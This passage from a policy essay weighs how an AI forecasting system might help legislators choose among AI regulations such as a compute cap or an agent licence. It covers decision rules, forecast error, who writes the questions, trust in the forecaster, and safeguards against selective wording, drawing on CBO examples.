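| Causal model | No new rule | Compute cap | Agent licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs cause most of the danger | 12 | 4 | 8 |
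| Better algorithms soon make up for the cap | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| The cap moves development abroad | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Average, with weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent | 10.2 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| Largest regret | 8 | 5 | 4 |

The cap has the lowest average risk, but the licence has the smallest worst-case regret. The weights given to the three models affect the average risks but not the regrets. If the models had started with equal weights, the licence would also have had the lowest average risk, at 7.9 percent against 8.5 percent for the cap.

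This makes regret attractive when the weights come largely from the prior. But regret depends on which models are listed. Removing the bottom model would make the cap the best or joint-best choice in every future, and someone who opposed the cap could add a far-fetched model in which the cap does terrible harm. Weights can limit the influence of such models.

Robust decision-making requires forecasts, although it is sometimes presented as an alternative to forecasting. To fill in this table, an analyst needs a forecast for every policy under every model, and a single risk figure would be useless for that. If the Predictor showed legislators the rows as well as the average, both schools could use its output.

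### Whether ranking needs less accuracy

Supporters of policy forecasts can argue that legislators only need to know which option is safer, and that this is easier than knowing how dangerous each one is. It depends on how much the errors have in common. If two forecasts each have errors with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the error in the difference between them has standard deviation

σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

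If forecasts for two policies have the same typical error, the predicted difference between the policies has a smaller typical error only when the correlation between the two forecasts' errors is greater than 0.5. Suppose each forecast is typically off by three points and the true gap between the policies is 3.3 points. If the errors are unrelated, the forecaster ranks the policies correctly about 78 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, this rises to about 99 percent. If the gap is only 0.3 points, the forecaster ranks them correctly about 59 percent of the time, even with a correlation of 0.9.

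Errors about how dangerous AI is in general would affect every policy's forecast, so the errors in those forecasts should be highly correlated. Errors about whether developers would move abroad affect the forecast for a compute cap far more than the baseline. CBO's error about the mandate was of this second kind, but CBO still got the order of the options right because the mandate's effect had an obvious direction, which the effect of a compute cap may not have.

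A correct ranking may also not be enough to decide a vote. A cap that cuts the risk by a third could lower it from 9 to 6 percent or from 0.09 to 0.06 percent. The cap ranks first either way, but many legislators would accept a large economic cost only in the first case. They can use a ranking to choose among policies that cost about the same, but to decide whether to adopt any of them, they need the absolute level of risk, which is the number Narayanan and Kapoor trust least.

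### Questions that no forecast settles

Two legislators can accept every figure in a forecast and still vote differently. In 2017, one could vote to end the health insurance mandate because repeal was forecast to reduce deficits by $338 billion, and another could vote against repeal because it was forecast to leave 13 million more people uninsured. Legislators can disagree even more about the value of AI regulation. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would prevent about eight million expected deaths among people alive today. Someone who also counts people who might be born later will value the same cut far more, and may consider it worth almost any sacrifice.

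An overall figure can also hide who is harmed. Hong and Hopkins describe CBO's forecast for new work requirements in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. CBO expects 2.9 million people to lose coverage in 2034 because they don't meet the requirements or qualify for an exception, and another 2.8 million to lose it even though they do, because of the extra steps in applying. Nearly half of the 5.7 million total are therefore people the rule was not meant to exclude. Legislators should ask for a similar breakdown in forecasts for an agent licence, since small developers with safe products might give up because of the paperwork. The legislators can then decide whether that effect is acceptable.

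Whoever writes the questions has a good deal of power. Asking only about deaths by 2030 makes doing nothing look better if a cap's harms come early and its benefits late, and asking only about deaths in the United States leaves out everyone else. CBO works mainly for congressional committees, giving priority to those that handle the budget and taxes, so a member without a committee's support may wait for an answer. A legislature that bought access to a Predictor would have to decide whether the minority party could also ask questions, and how many.

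#### Whether opponents would trust it

CBO hires without regard to party, publishes many of its models and reports on its own accuracy. These steps should help it earn trust, but its opponents still attack it. When CBO lowered its estimate for the individual mandate, *Good Riddance, Individual Mandate Tax* (2018), a paper by Republican staff on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, cited the revision as evidence that CBO's projections were unreliable. An agency that openly corrects its forecasts gives critics evidence to use against it, and the Predictor's operators would face the same problem each time they retrained it on new data.

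LawZero would also have a weaker claim to neutrality. An American opponent of a cap could point out that the Canadian and German governments fund it and that its founder has warned publicly of catastrophe. Neither fact makes a forecast wrong, and consequence-invariance is meant to keep the preferences of funders and founder out of the Predictor. But few legislators could check whether it does, and the rest would have to trust experts their opponents had chosen.

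### Safeguards

Publishing a log of every query would solve much of the problem of selective wording. If the log showed that a bill's sponsors had tried 100 versions and quoted the lowest forecast, anyone could recalculate the result from all 100. CBO keeps some of its advice on draft bills confidential, and legislators would probably want the same from a Predictor, because a public log would reveal their negotiating positions. The operator could keep the log sealed during drafting and release it a few days before the vote. The log should also include the queries the guardrail blocked.

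Legislatures could also let rival groups write the questions. Supporters and opponents of a cap would each submit a definition of harm, a deadline and a baseline before seeing any forecast, and the Predictor would answer both sets. If both sets of forecasts showed lower risk under the cap, opponents would have to argue about its cost or about the Predictor. If the forecasts conflicted, members would know that the result depended on the choice of question, and could debate that choice openly.

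Using several predictors would protect against faults in any one of them, just as CBO gives Congress an alternative to the White House's budget office. The predictors would need different developers, priors and methods of sorting claims from facts. Even then, they would learn from much the same published record. If five predictors were each typically off by three points and their errors had a correlation of 0.6, averaging their forecasts would reduce the typical error only to about 2.5 points. The disagreements between them might be more useful than the average, because a legislator could ask which assumption led one predictor to forecast better results from the cap and another from the licence.
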